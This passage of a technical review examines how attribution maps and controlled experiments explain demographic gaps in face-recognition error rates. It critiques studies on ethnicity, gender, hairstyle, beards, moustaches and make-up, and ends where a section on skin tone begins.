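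Any two sets of people will produce somewhat different maps, so the auditor also needs to know how large a difference to expect by chance. Maps vary considerably between individuals. Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, made maps for 1,000 celebrities with nine matchers. They scaled each map to add up to 1 and measured the overlap between maps *P* and *Q* as the sum of √(*PQ*) over all pixels, which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with nothing in common. Two maps of the same person overlapped by 0.32 to 0.57, depending on the matcher, and maps of different people by 0.04 to 0.13. Some of this difference may come from alignment, because the researchers aligned each person's photographs to a reference picture of that person. Even so, a group's average map can easily depend on who is in the group.

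To estimate how much the two groups' maps would differ by chance, the auditor can pool the people from both groups, divide them at random into two new groups of the original sizes, and recalculate the difference between the maps, perhaps 1,000 times. Each person's photographs have to stay together, or the chance differences will look too small. The auditor should also record the largest difference anywhere on the map for each random split, since chance differences could appear in many places. If the difference between the real groups at the forehead, for example, is larger than 95% of these maximums, chance is an unlikely explanation.

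### Variation maps for four ethnic groups

Fu and Damer tested two ArcFace matchers, with 100-layer and 50-layer networks, on two collections of photographs, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) and Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW). Both collections divide people into African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian groups, though BFW labels the African group Black and the Caucasian group White. All the test pairs show two people from the same group. The table gives the larger matcher's error rates at a threshold meant to give an overall FMR of 0.1%.

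| Group | RFW, FMR | RFW, FNMR | BFW, FMR | BFW, FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.04% | 5.7% |
| Asian | 8.0% | 0.4% | 0.36% | 16.0% |
| African | 9.0% | 0.2% | 0.18% | 10.9% |
| Indian | 8.1% | 0.3% | 0.21% | 10.5% |

The RFW false match rates average 6.5%, far above the intended 0.1%, even though Fu and Damer describe setting the threshold on the entire test dataset. This makes the rates unreliable as measures of the matcher itself. Comparing groups is safer because the same threshold was used for all of them. RFW has 3,000 impostor pairs per group, so the African and Caucasian rates correspond to about 270 and 30 false matches, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

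Score-CAM produced an attribution map for each photograph. The average maps of the four groups looked almost identical, as did the distributions of their values. Fu and Damer concluded that the averages could not explain the unequal error rates, so they compared the variation maps, using Caucasian faces as the reference. African faces differed from the reference mainly around the mouth, chin and forehead, Asian faces on the cheeks and forehead, and Indian faces at the nose and the outer corners of the eyes. These patterns were largely consistent across both matchers and both collections.

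That consistency is the best evidence that the differences are real, because Fu and Damer do not report a random-split baseline. The size of chance differences can be roughly estimated from the standard error of a standard deviation, which for roughly normal data is about 1/√(2*n*) of its value. BFW has 5,000 photographs of 200 people in each ethnic group. If every photograph counted as independent, two groups with the same true variation would typically differ by less than 3%. If all the photographs of a person gave the same map, *n* would be 200 and differences of up to 14% would be unremarkable. The true figure lies somewhere between these two. However, chance differences are unlikely to recur in the same places in a second collection, so the choice of people sampled is less of a concern than a systematic difference between the groups' photographs.

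If one group's photographs included more fringes, beards, side views or harsh lighting, the variation maps would reflect that difference even if the matcher processed every face in the same way.

The differences between the maps also don't match the differences in error rates. On RFW, the matcher wrongly rejected a smaller share of genuine African pairs than Caucasian ones (0.2% against 0.5%), while on BFW it rejected nearly twice the share (10.9% against 5.7%). The RFW rates represent only about 6 and 15 pairs, so the reversal may be partly chance. Still, the pattern around the mouth, chin and forehead looks much the same in both datasets, so it can't explain an FNMR gap that changes direction between them. Fu and Damer suggest that Asian faces had the largest map differences because the matchers were among their least accurate on those faces. That fits the BFW results, but on RFW the FMR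 was higher for African faces.

False matches pose a more basic problem, because a map of one photograph contains no information about the other photograph in the pair. The importance of the mouth could vary widely among African faces without raising the similarity score of any two of them.

Fu and Damer found support for their maps in a study of facial measurements, in which the arcs around the chin and below the nose were among those that differed most between African Americans and Caucasians. That study had no results for Asian or Indian people to compare. Fu and Damer noted the agreement after seeing their maps, and it could easily have arisen by chance. If we divide a face into forehead, eyes, nose, cheeks, mouth and chin, a map that marks three of these six areas at random will include any two given areas one time in five. A difference in average anatomy between groups is also not the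 same as a difference in how much a network's activations vary within each group.

The comparison of women and men has the same weakness. On BFW, the larger matcher had a false match rate of 0.18% for women and 0.11% for men, with almost equal false non-match rates. The variation maps differed at the forehead and chin, which Fu and Damer link to research on how people judge the sex of a face, but fringes and beards also appear there.

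Besides reporting error rates, the study identifies a few facial regions that may help explain the ninefold gap in false matches. An auditor could edit the mouth and chin in impostor pairs from each group and measure whether scores change more for African pairs than for Caucasian ones. Until someone does this, the gap remains unexplained.

### Average maps that do differ

Other researchers have found clear differences between groups' average maps. Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *Distill and De-bias*, averaged Grad-CAM maps of frontal faces for two matchers, ArcFace and Crystalface, and found that the highlighted regions varied with skin tone and gender. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Attention Balance Network*, averaged pixel gradients over the RFW photographs. Their ArcFace matcher had a large sensitive region for Caucasian faces and a smaller one for darker-skinned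 faces. They argue that relying on a small area makes a matcher more vulnerable to noise and poor image quality.

The choice of tool could account for much of the disagreement with Fu and Damer. Score-CAM combines activations from a coarse grid, while Huang and colleagues start from the network's training task of assigning a photograph to one of *N* identities. They take the gradient of

$$T=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(P_{\max}-P_i)=P_{\max}-\frac{1}{N}$$

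where *P<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of identity *i* and *P*<sub>max</sub> is the highest of these. The simplification holds because the probabilities add up to 1. The map therefore shows which pixels affect the network's confidence in its best guess among the training identities, and no second photograph is involved.

The network's confidence can distort such a map. The gradient of a probability *P* contains the factor *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 when *P* is 0.5 but only 0.09 when *P* is 0.9. Two groups' maps could therefore differ considerably in strength even if the network used the same parts of their faces, and on a shared colour scale the weaker map would seem to cover a smaller area. Huang and colleagues report that confidence differed between the four groups during training. Comparing the maps at equal confidence would show whether the smaller region is real.

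Huang and colleagues also changed the maps, which is more informative than only comparing them. If unequal maps cause unequal accuracy, making the maps alike should narrow the gap. They trained a second network to guess a person's race from the gradient map, and trained the matcher to make that guess impossible. They also blacked out the most sensitive areas of the training photographs to force the matcher to use more of the face. A third component, which does not use maps, adjusts training to even out confidence. The table shows accuracy on RFW, with the standard deviation across all four groups in the last column.

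| Training method | Caucasian | African | Difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ArcFace | 96.18% | 93.98% | 2.20 | 1.11 |
| Blacking out random areas | 96.20% | 94.57% | 1.63 | 0.78 |
| Evening out confidence | 96.23% | 95.15% | 1.08 | 0.65 |
| Making maps alike | 95.93% | 94.90% | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| Blacking out sensitive areas | 96.16% | 95.08% | 1.08 | 0.64 |
| Full method | 95.78% | 94.71% | 1.07 | 0.56 |

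The gap shrank, but evening out confidence without any maps shrank it almost as much. That component alone was also more accurate than the full method for all four groups. The full method has the lowest standard deviation partly because it made the matcher less accurate on Caucasian faces. With 6,000 pairs per group, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the small differences between the last four rows mean little.

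Random blacking out, which also needs no attribution, achieved about half of the reduction in the African–Caucasian gap. These results fit two explanations equally well. Unequal maps may be a cause of the gap, or several kinds of extra regularization may help the groups on which the matcher was weakest and make the maps more similar as a side effect.

Dhar and colleagues' remedy leaves the same doubt about whether differences in the maps cause the gap in accuracy. They trained a network on light-skinned faces, then trained a copy on dark-skinned faces while keeping its templates close to the original's. The copy had more similar maps for the two groups and a smaller gap in accuracy. But the training acted on the templates rather than the maps, so it may have produced both improvements without one causing the other. Their training photographs had no skin-tone labels, so they counted Caucasian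 and Asian faces as light and African and Indian faces as dark.

### Matchers trained without one group

Researchers can also study a gap by creating one on purpose. In *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2019) trained small matchers on only white faces or only Black faces. At an FMR of 1%, the matcher trained on white faces accepted 79.2% of genuine white pairs and 34.3% of genuine Black pairs. The matcher trained on Black faces accepted 28.9% and 84.3%, respectively. The maps also differed. The white-trained matcher responded to the whole face and its outline, while the Black-trained one responded mostly to the lips and the area above the eyes.

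However, the white faces came from Multi-PIE, a laboratory collection with varied lighting and expressions, and the Black faces came from the MORPH mugshots, so each matcher had learned a type of photograph as well as a group of people. Nagpal and colleagues checked their accuracy results on RFW, where the matcher trained on Black faces still did about 22% worse on white faces than the one trained on white faces. The loss was much larger on Multi-PIE, which suggests that the type of photograph contributed much to the original result and could have affected the maps too.

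In *Recognition Performance Variation Across Demographic Groups*, Huber, Luu and Damer (2024) mapped pairs of photographs instead of single ones, so their maps explain the scores that produce errors. They applied two attribution tools to five matchers, which had been given different patterns of bias by leaving groups out of training. For the group that fared worst, attribution tended to be spread widely over the image in the more biased matchers and concentrated on the main facial features in the less biased ones.

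This finding is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' explanation that the problem is reliance on too small an area. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since one compares groups within a matcher and the other compares matchers on the same group. But an auditor couldn't take either a narrow map or a wide one as a sign of bias.

Poor recognition may also make a map look wide. Suppose random effects of masking add a credit of 0.01 everywhere. If covering the eyes truly lowers a good matcher's score by 0.20, the map has 0.21 at the eyes and 0.01 in the background, or 5% as much. If a poor matcher's score falls by only 0.04, the values are 0.05 and 0.01, so the background has 20% as much credit as the eyes. After rescaling, the second map looks more spread out, although neither matcher uses the background. To rule this out, a tester could compare the biased matcher with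 one that is equally inaccurate on the same faces for another reason, such as too little training overall.

In *Frequency Matters*, Huber and colleagues used the same approach with frequency masking. They trained one matcher on about 300,000 photographs of 7,000 people from each of four groups, and four more, each with one group left out. The table gives their accuracy on RFW.

| Group left out | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
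|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.92% | 93.30% | 95.67% | 94.02% |
| African | 80.25% | 92.33% | 94.88% | 93.15% |
| Asian | 92.30% | 83.97% | 95.22% | 93.32% |
| Caucasian | 91.93% | 92.78% | 90.88% | 93.10% |
| Indian | 92.05% | 92.73% | 95.28% | 90.17% |

Leaving African faces out of the training data cut accuracy on them by almost 13 percentage points, nearly tripling the errors. It also removed a quarter of the training data, but accuracy on the other groups fell by only 0.8 to 1.0 points, so the smaller training set explains little of the loss. Even with balanced training, the first matcher was 2.75 points less accurate on African faces than on Caucasian ones. Accuracy counts false matches and false non-matches together, so an auditor can't tell from the table which kind the extra errors were.

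To compare groups, the researchers averaged each frequency band's share of the influence over all the pairs in a group:

$$P_{b,e}=\frac{1}{O_e}\sum_{i=1}^{O_e}p_{i,b,e}$$

where *p<sub>i,b,e</sub>* is the share of band *b* for pair *i* in group *e*, and *O<sub>e</sub>* is the number of pairs. They then ranked the four groups within each band. In most matchers, African faces ranked highest for low frequencies (coarse detail) and lowest for high frequencies (fine detail). Asian faces mostly showed the opposite pattern.

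Ranks show the direction of a difference but not its size. Average shares of 25.1%, 25.0%, 24.9% and 24.8% produce the same ranking as 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. The researchers chose ranks because they were interested in trends, and put the unranked plots in a supplement. The low-frequency and high-frequency results are also not independent, because the shares for each pair add up to 100%. A group with a larger low-frequency share must therefore have a smaller share from the remaining frequencies.

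The photographs may also explain some of the pattern. If the African photographs in RFW contain less fine detail, perhaps because of underexposure, removing fine detail will change their scores less with any matcher. But the photographs can't explain differences between matchers tested on the same images. When the training data lacked African faces, low frequencies gained even more weight on African pairs and middle frequencies lost some, so this shift must come from the matcher.

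A matcher with no African faces in its training data relies relatively more on coarse detail when it compares African faces, which is the clearest finding the study adds to the accuracy table. A plausible reason is that the matcher never learned which fine details tell these faces apart. If so, the missing training data caused the shift toward coarse detail, and filtering the photographs to reverse the shift would not improve the matcher.

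Leaving out Caucasian or Indian faces also raised the weight of low frequencies for the missing group, but leaving out Asian faces lowered the weight of the lowest band and raised the weight of a slightly higher one.

Two matchers that the researchers had not trained themselves are a more serious exception. AdaFace was 7.48 percentage points less accurate on African faces than on Caucasian ones, and ElasticFace-Cos was 7.47 points less accurate. Yet high frequencies ranked higher for African faces than for the other groups in AdaFace but not in ElasticFace-Cos. A matcher can evidently have a large accuracy gap without the usual high-frequency pattern, so an auditor can't use that pattern to diagnose a gap. Huber and colleagues leave for future work whether reducing differences in frequency use would reduce bias.

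### Why maps work better on gender classifiers

Group-level maps have been more successful with gender classifiers. John and colleagues trained one on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and found that its average map highlighted the corners of the eyes. They had expected it to highlight the mouth, jaw and cheeks, where facial hair and bone structure differ. They suspected that the classifier was relying on eye make-up, which celebrities often wear, and tested this on a few photographs of people with and without it. In every case, make-up lowered the classifier's confidence that a man was male, and it sometimes reversed the label. The absence of make-up had a smaller effect on the results for women.

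The test was small, and the photographs may have differed in more than make-up. But the map showed the researchers an unexpected feature at the corners of the eyes, which error rates for women and men would not have revealed. They then checked the feature by looking at the classifier's output.

Sarridis and colleagues tested FaceX on 12 gender and age classifiers, each trained on photographs chosen so that a particular feature was strongly correlated with the label. In one training set, for example, 99% of the women and 1% of the men wore lipstick, and FaceX ranked the lips first among its 19 regions. Across the 12 classifiers, the region containing the chosen feature had an average rank of 2.25, compared with about 10 for a random ordering. FaceX did less well on the gender classifiers trained with eyeglasses and earrings, ranking those regions sixth and fifth. Nearby features such as the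 eyes ranked above the glasses, and the lips ranked above the earrings, possibly because women who wore earrings also tended to wear lipstick.

The researchers also compared two gender classifiers without planted shortcuts. The lips ranked first for the one trained on CelebA, where lipstick and gender are closely linked, but thirteenth for the one trained on FairFace, which is balanced by gender and race. This comparison is a useful control because it shows that FaceX doesn't rank the lips first for every gender classifier. For each region, FaceX also displays the small squares of real photographs that received the most credit. When the researchers tied race to gender in the training data, the map highlighted skin, and the squares showed mainly dark skin. A map of locations alone could not have revealed the skin tone.

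Averaging maps suits a gender classifier because a shortcut such as lipstick affects the same label in the same way in thousands of photographs. A matcher has to tell individuals apart, and the features that identify Ana may be useless for identifying Bea. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found little overlap between different people's maps, which is consistent with this. When a matcher relies on different features for different people, an average will mostly show the middle of the face.

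Borsukiewicz and colleagues found a difference between women and men by measuring similarity scores rather than comparing the maps' shapes. Covering the 1% of pixels that their maps ranked highest lowered the scores by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.029 for random positions. The drop was about a fifth larger for women (0.125) than for men (0.104), but this doesn't show which feature was responsible or how many more genuine pairs would fall below a threshold.

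False matches may offer a better chance of finding a shared feature. If pairs of Black women often score too high because their hairstyles are similar, hair should receive extra credit in many of those pairs' similarity maps. An auditor could collect impostor pairs of Black women that scored just above the threshold and impostor pairs of White women with similar scores, then check whether hair's credit differs more between the two sets than between random splits of the same people. If it did, the next step would be to change the hair and see whether the false matches disappeared.

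## Testing hairstyle and facial hair

Researchers have tested the effect of hair mostly without attribution maps. Some chose photographs in which women and men had similar hair, and others pasted beards and moustaches onto clean-shaven faces. Both groups found that hair affects scores, and in one collection of mugshots it seems to explain much of the gap between women and men.

### Three ways hair can affect a score

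Hair can hide part of the face, which leaves the matcher less to compare. The matcher can also use hair as an identity cue, so a haircut makes two photographs of the same person less similar, and a shared hairstyle makes photographs of different people more similar. Finally, hair can make people in one group look more alike than people in another. Many men are bearded or bald but hardly any women are, so two men picked at random often differ in this respect, while two women seldom do.

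*The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, by Bhatta and colleagues, has some evidence that hair affects scores both by hiding the face and by acting as a cue. For white women, genuine pairs scored lower when hair filled more than half of both photographs than when it filled less than a quarter of both, while impostor pairs scored about the same. We would expect this if hair were simply hiding the face. Pairs with very different amounts of hair scored lower whether or not they showed the same woman, which suggests that hair is also a cue. Among African-American men, impostor pairs scored highest when both men were bald and lowest when only one was.

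A masking map can show that a matcher uses hair as a cue, but not that hair lowers the score by hiding other features. Suppose that two photographs of Ana score 0.64 when her hair is tied back in both and 0.55 when it is loose in both. If the loose hair only hides her ears and cheeks, covering it with a grey patch leaves the score at 0.55, so the map does not highlight the hair even though it lowered the score by 0.09. If the matcher uses the hair as a cue, covering it might lower the score to 0.48, and the map would highlight it.

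Maps are even worse at showing whether faces vary more in one group than in another. A similarity map of two women might highlight their chins, but it can't show whether the chins are unusually alike or merely both beardless. An auditor has to compare many pairs of women with many pairs of men to find that out.

### Equalising the visible face and make-up

Albiero and Bowyer (2020), in *Is Face Recognition Sexist?*, tried to show the matcher equal amounts of women's and men's faces. They found the part of the crop that showed face in at least 10% of the women's images, and blacked out everything else in all the photographs. For each woman's photograph, they chose the man's photograph whose visible face overlapped most with hers. They measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that are face in both images divided by the number that are face in either. If two faces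 cover 5,000 pixels each and share 4,000, the IoU is 4,000/6,000, or 0.67.

This left 4,730 photographs of each sex for Caucasians in MORPH and 12,383 for African Americans. Women's genuine scores rose to match men's, but their impostor scores stayed higher. Blacking out the edges also removed much of the hair, so the genuine scores might have improved partly because a misleading cue was gone, and not only because the visible face was equalised.

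The follow-up, *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, added a commercial matcher and a set of web photographs of Asian celebrities. On the celebrity photographs, equalising how much of the face was visible narrowed the gap in false non-matches but did not close it. Albiero and colleagues then used software to label photographs as showing make-up or not, and selected equal numbers of women and men within each label. The gap on the celebrity photographs narrowed further, and results for Caucasian women in MORPH improved. The yes-or-no labels didn't record how heavy the make-up was or whether it changed between two photographs of the same woman, so this test may understate the effect of make-up.

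Tests of commercial systems provide some independent support. Across 148 systems tested at the Maryland Test Facility, a biometrics laboratory, Sirotin (2021) found that men tended to get higher genuine scores than women. When the stored photograph was taken on the same day as the new one, the share of systems with a gender effect fell by more than half. Sirotin attributed the effect to changes in appearance over time. Hair and make-up are obvious candidates, though the comparison doesn't isolate their effects.

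Albiero and Bowyer thought the remaining gap in impostor scores was biological, because women's faces vary less than men's. They measured this variation with eigenfaces, a set of standard patterns that can be combined to approximate any face in a collection. Capturing 95% of the variation took 187 patterns for Caucasian women and 222 for Caucasian men, and 229 for African American women and 287 for African American men. But in a smaller and younger collection, women's faces took slightly more patterns than men's (82 compared with 80).

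This analysis included the chin and upper lip, and most of the MORPH men had facial hair, which could account for some of the variety that Albiero and Bowyer attribute to biology. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* also casts doubt on the biological explanation. Selecting women and men with similar variation in face height, or with similar width-to-height ratios, made no visible difference to the gap. These measures are crude, though, and women's faces could still be more alike in some other respect.

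### Balancing hairstyle between women and men

Bhatta and colleagues dropped every photograph that their software classified as bald or as showing facial hair. For each remaining photograph of a woman, they found the photograph of a man whose hair region overlapped most with hers, and kept the pair only if the overlap (IoU) was at least 0.8.

They measured the gap between the sexes with d-prime, the distance between two groups' average scores in units of their typical spread:

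$$d'=\frac{|\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

Here the averages are of women's and men's scores, and the σs are their standard deviations. If women's impostor pairs average 0.05 and men's 0.02, and both have a standard deviation of 0.06, then d′ is 0.5. A d′ of zero means the averages are equal.

The table gives the results for ArcFace. The last two columns come from 1,000 random subsets of the original photographs, each the same size as the balanced subset. They indicate how much d′ would vary from reducing the number of photographs alone.

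| Photographs | Scores | d′ before | d′ after balancing | Random subsets, mean | Random subsets, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH, African American | Impostor | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.503 | 0.019 |
| MORPH, African American | Genuine | 0.283 | 0.003 | 0.305 | 0.147 |
| MORPH, Caucasian | Impostor | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.235 | 0.030 |
| MORPH, Caucasian | Genuine | 0.208 | 0.004 | 0.402 | 0.252 |
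| Notre Dame, Caucasian | Impostor | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.239 | 0.091 |
| Notre Dame, Caucasian | Genuine | 0.228 | 0.000 | 0.276 | 0.236 |

For African Americans, balancing removed three-quarters of the impostor gap that remained after equalising the visible face. This fits the idea that beards and baldness make men look less alike. But Bhatta and colleagues dropped bald men, dropped bearded men and matched hair regions together, so the table doesn't show how much each step contributed.

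The impostor gap for Caucasians in MORPH fell by only a quarter with ArcFace. With a second matcher, trained on equal numbers of women and men, the gap fell from 0.287 to 0.113. Both tests used the same balanced photographs, so how much of the gap hair explains depends on the matcher.

Bhatta and colleagues describe the fall from 0.509 to 0.129 as a reduction of about 75% in the gap in false match rates. That isn't quite right, because d′ compares average scores, while false matches come from the few impostor pairs with exceptionally high scores. We can get a rough idea of the effect on false matches by assuming that both sexes' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread. If the threshold is four standard deviations above the men's average, about 3 in 100,000 of the men's impostor pairs are false matches. The women's average is d′ standard deviations closer to the threshold, so

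$$\frac{\mathrm{FMR}_{\text{women}}}{\mathrm{FMR}_{\text{men}}}=\frac{1-\Phi(4-d')}{1-\Phi(4)}$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. For African Americans the ratio falls from 7.6 to 1.7, and for Caucasians from 2.7 to 2.1. Real scores may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, so an auditor should count false matches directly.

### How far to trust the balanced results

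Bhatta and colleagues treat a result as unlikely to be chance if it lies more than one standard deviation from the mean of the random subsets. That's a weak test, since about a third of random subsets would pass it. The African-American impostor result is about 20 standard deviations from the mean, which passes any reasonable test. The Caucasian impostor result in MORPH is only 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, and the genuine results for ArcFace are between 1.2 and 2.1.

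The results for genuine pairs are weak because so few pairs were left. The balanced Caucasian subset has 684 photographs of 522 men and 684 of 481 women. If most people with more than one photograph had two, that makes roughly 160 genuine pairs for men and 200 for women, and d′ would have a standard error of about 0.1 even if the pairs were independent. Samples of this size therefore can't establish that d′ is as close to zero as the values of 0.004 and 0.000 suggest. It is reasonable to believe that the gap in genuine scores shrank, especially since Albiero and Bowyer found the same with far more photographs, but these results don't justify concluding that hairstyle accounts for 98 or 100% of the gap.

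The strongest result has a different problem, an inaccurate facial-hair classifier. When Bhatta and colleagues tested it on 100 clean-shaven men from each group, it correctly classed 81 of the Caucasians as clean-shaven but only 32 of the African Americans. The classifier had found no facial hair in 10% of the African-American men's photographs. If it misses two clean-shaven men in three, the true share of clean-shaven photographs is nearer 30%, and the researchers discarded most of the clean-shaven Black men along with the bearded ones.

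The men who remained may not be typical. Bhatta and colleagues say that shadow or variation in skin pigmentation can make the classifier detect a beard on a clean-shaven man. The men it classified as clean-shaven may therefore have had lighter skin or brighter photographs than the rest, which could partly explain the fall from 0.509 to 0.129. Repeating the test with a better classifier, such as the one from *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023), would help to check this. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the test on newer matchers.

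The first version of the paper said that hairstyle differences were enough to explain nearly all of the gap between women and men. The published version calls them "a major causal factor", which the evidence supports better.

### Beards and moustaches

The effect of facial hair can be tested using only photographs of men. Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023), in *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias*, trained software to outline facial hair and measured how much of the crop the hair filled. For each racial group, they set a threshold that gave an overall FMR of 1 in 10,000, then counted false matches for different kinds of pair in photographs of other men. The table gives false matches per 10,000 impostor pairs. In the table, a beard fills at least 10% of the crop, and a large beard at least 15%.

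| Impostor pair | African-American men | Caucasian men |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean-shaven | 2.55 | 1.28 |
| One clean-shaven, one bearded | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Both with large beards | 3.61 | 10.01 |

Two Caucasian men with large beards were about 26 times as likely to be falsely matched as a bearded man and a clean-shaven one. For African-American men, the ratio was about 11. The higher rates could arise because the system counts a shared beard as a similarity or because beards hide much of what distinguishes the men's faces.

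Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating these two explanations in *Facial Hair Area in Face Recognition Across Demographics*. They edited photographs of 4,958 Caucasian and 2,267 African-American men with no facial hair, changing only the area of a moustache, a chin beard or a full beard without a moustache. They filled that area with black, white, the man's average skin colour, his average hair colour, or pixels from a real beard.

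Adding the same kind of facial hair to both photographs of a genuine pair barely changed the score. In impostor pairs it raised the score, and the moustache generally had the largest effect despite covering the smallest area. With real beard pixels on Caucasian faces, a moustache shifted impostor scores about five times as much as a chin beard more than twice its size. A contrasting moustache seems to raise scores mainly because the matcher treats it as a shared feature, rather than because it hides skin. If hiding skin were the main cause, the full beard should have had the largest effect, since it covered more than 4.5 times the area of the moustache. The full beard did have the largest effect when the researchers filled the facial hair area with the man's own skin colour, which hides the detail of the face without adding anything that stands out.

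The pasted moustaches don't look real, and copies of the same hair may be more alike than two men's actual moustaches. But pairs of men with moustaches also had the highest impostor scores in real photographs, in three of the four racial groups tested. Wu and colleagues suggest that Black men were the exception because their facial hair contrasts less with their skin, which would fit the results with skin-coloured patches.

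Facial hair can also change which race a system recognizes more accurately. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, measured the distance between genuine and impostor scores using d′, where a higher value means better recognition. The AdaFace matcher, trained on 12 million photographs, was more accurate for Caucasian men when both photographs were clean-shaven, and more accurate for African-American men when one or both showed facial hair. A test could therefore show lower accuracy for either group, depending on how many of the men had facial hair.

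Accuracy rose for every kind of pair as the training set grew from 120,000 photographs to 12 million, but the differences in accuracy between them also grew. The researchers also varied the share of bearded photographs in training while keeping the same 5,000 men and the same number of photographs of each. The table gives d′ for three of the mixtures.

| Men's training photographs | African American: both clean-shaven | One bearded | Both bearded | Caucasian: both clean-shaven | One bearded | Both bearded |
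|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean-shaven | 5.17 | 5.29 | 5.75 | 5.35 | 4.76 | 5.36 |
| Half bearded | 5.18 | 5.36 | 6.00 | 5.34 | 5.00 | 5.65 |
| All bearded | 5.12 | 5.19 | 5.91 | 5.16 | 4.52 | 5.50 |

The even mixture is best or nearly best in every column. Even so, Caucasian men who had shaved or grown a beard between photographs remained harder to recognise than those who were bearded in both. Wu and colleagues report more success. They say the accuracy difference fell by over 40% when a larger share of the training photographs showed moustaches. But their detailed results, averaged over two training sets, range from a 66% reduction to a 151% increase, depending on the racial group, the kind of pair and how the researchers chose the photographs.

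Changing the threshold worked better than changing the training data. In the 2023 study, Ozturk and colleagues gave each kind of pair its own threshold, and the ratio between the highest and lowest FMR fell from 25.9 to 1.3 for Caucasian men and from 10.8 to 1.8 for African-American men. The 1.8 figure leaves out two of the five random divisions of the data, because one kind of pair had no false matches in those two. To use this method, an operator would need software that reliably measures beards in its own photographs. A higher threshold for bearded pairs would also reject more genuine pairs, though genuine bearded pairs tend to score relatively high.

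### Is a balanced test a fair one?

Bhatta and colleagues describe their hairstyle-balanced photographs as "a fair evaluation of accuracy across gender". Albiero and Bowyer go further, arguing that lower accuracy for women is largely due to biology and hairstyle conventions, "and not to face recognition methods and training datasets". A 2025 review by researchers at the Swiss institute Idiap similarly concludes that hair, beards and make-up can end up "mimicking demographic bias", according to Biometric Update's *Fairness in facial recognition hinges on mix of factors, including cultural norms*.

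A test in which women's hair resembles men's doesn't measure how well a matcher works for people with the hairstyles they actually have. It doesn't help a woman whom a border gate rejects because she has changed her hairstyle. The balanced Caucasian subset contained only about one in sixteen of the women's photographs in MORPH. Testing on it can help show whether a matcher treats a woman and a man with similar hair alike, but not whether it works equally well for women and men in general.

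Tracing an accuracy gap to hair doesn't rule out a fault in the matcher. Hair changes the photograph, but the matcher determines how much that changes the score, and developers can influence this through training and thresholds. This objection seems right for false non-matches, where the person at the gate is who they claim to be and has done nothing unusual. Albiero and colleagues say that developers should try to make accuracy more equal whatever the cause of the difference.

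The case for balancing is stronger when the concern is deliberate fraud, for the same reason that testers pair impostors by age and sex. A man using a borrowed passport can shave to match the photograph, so a test with many pairs of bearded and clean-shaven men makes the system look more secure than it is. Balancing is less realistic for a police search, where a false match is an accident and depends on the hairstyles of the people in the database.

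An auditor should therefore report error rates for people with the hair and facial hair they normally have, and use the balanced comparison to help explain those rates. The explanation matters because it affects the remedy. An operator can ask people to move hair away from their faces or to supply a newer photograph. But Ozturk and colleagues point out that a border officer can hardly ask a traveller to shave, though the officer can ask him to remove a mask.

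Human review may not correct the matcher's mistakes about hair. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reports that participants in a photo lineup experiment sometimes rejected true matches because the hairstyle had changed, for example from braids to a buzz cut. The experiment was not designed to test this, so it does not show how often it happens. If this is common, a change of hair could lower a person's rank in a search and then lead the reviewer to pass over them.

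### What attribution contributed

Researchers found the hair effect without using attribution. Albiero and Bowyer labelled the pixels in each crop and counted how many showed face, while Bhatta and colleagues sorted photographs according to hair. Fu and Damer's later attribution maps differed between women and men at the forehead and chin, but hair is only one possible explanation.

The forehead would have been a poor place to start, even for someone who took the maps as a clue about hair. Albiero and colleagues say that in an earlier study they looked only at hair covering the forehead and concluded that hairstyle was not driving the gap. The chin would have been a better clue, since facial hair turned out to affect impostor scores. But beards lower the scores of some pairs of men and raise those of others, which a difference between maps of single photographs couldn't have shown.

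Maps might have worked better for moustaches, which are small, sit in the same place on aligned faces and contrast with the skin around them, at least on lighter faces. Similarity maps of false matches between men could have highlighted the upper lip before anyone thought to label moustaches separately from beards.

Wu and colleagues' edited photographs would make a good test of this. An auditor could take pairs of photographs of different clean-shaven men that score just below the match threshold, add a moustache to both photographs in each pair, and keep the pairs that become false matches. Only the moustaches could have caused the change, so a faithful method should assign more importance to the upper lip after the edit than before. Repeating the test with the skin-coloured patch would show whether the method responds to the moustache itself or to any change in that part of the face.

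## Testing skin tone

A moustache occupies a small, known part of the face, so a map can at least highlight it specifically. Skin covers most of the face, so almost any map of a comparison will highlight some of it. A highlighted cheek might mean that the matcher uses the shape of the cheekbone or the skin's texture, shading or colour. Covering the cheek can't show which of these matters because it removes them all at once.

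Attribution is more useful here if it assigns credit to lightness instead of to places. Suppose an auditor has the network's weights and calculates how the score *s* responds to the lightness *L<sub>i</sub>* of each skin pixel. Making all the skin lighter by a small amount δ changes the score by about

$$\Delta s\approx\delta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{skin}}\frac{\partial s}{\partial L_i}$$

The signs of the gradients matter when they are added up. If four patches of skin have gradients of +0.004, −0.004, +0.003 and −0.002, their sum is 0.001, but a map that drops the signs gives 0.013. Lightening all four patches by 10 units would change the score by only about 0.01. The matcher in this example responds to shading, the differences in lightness between patches, and hardly at all to overall skin tone. The formula holds only for small changes, so the auditor has to edit the photograph to measure the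 effect of a large one.

### Measuring skin tone

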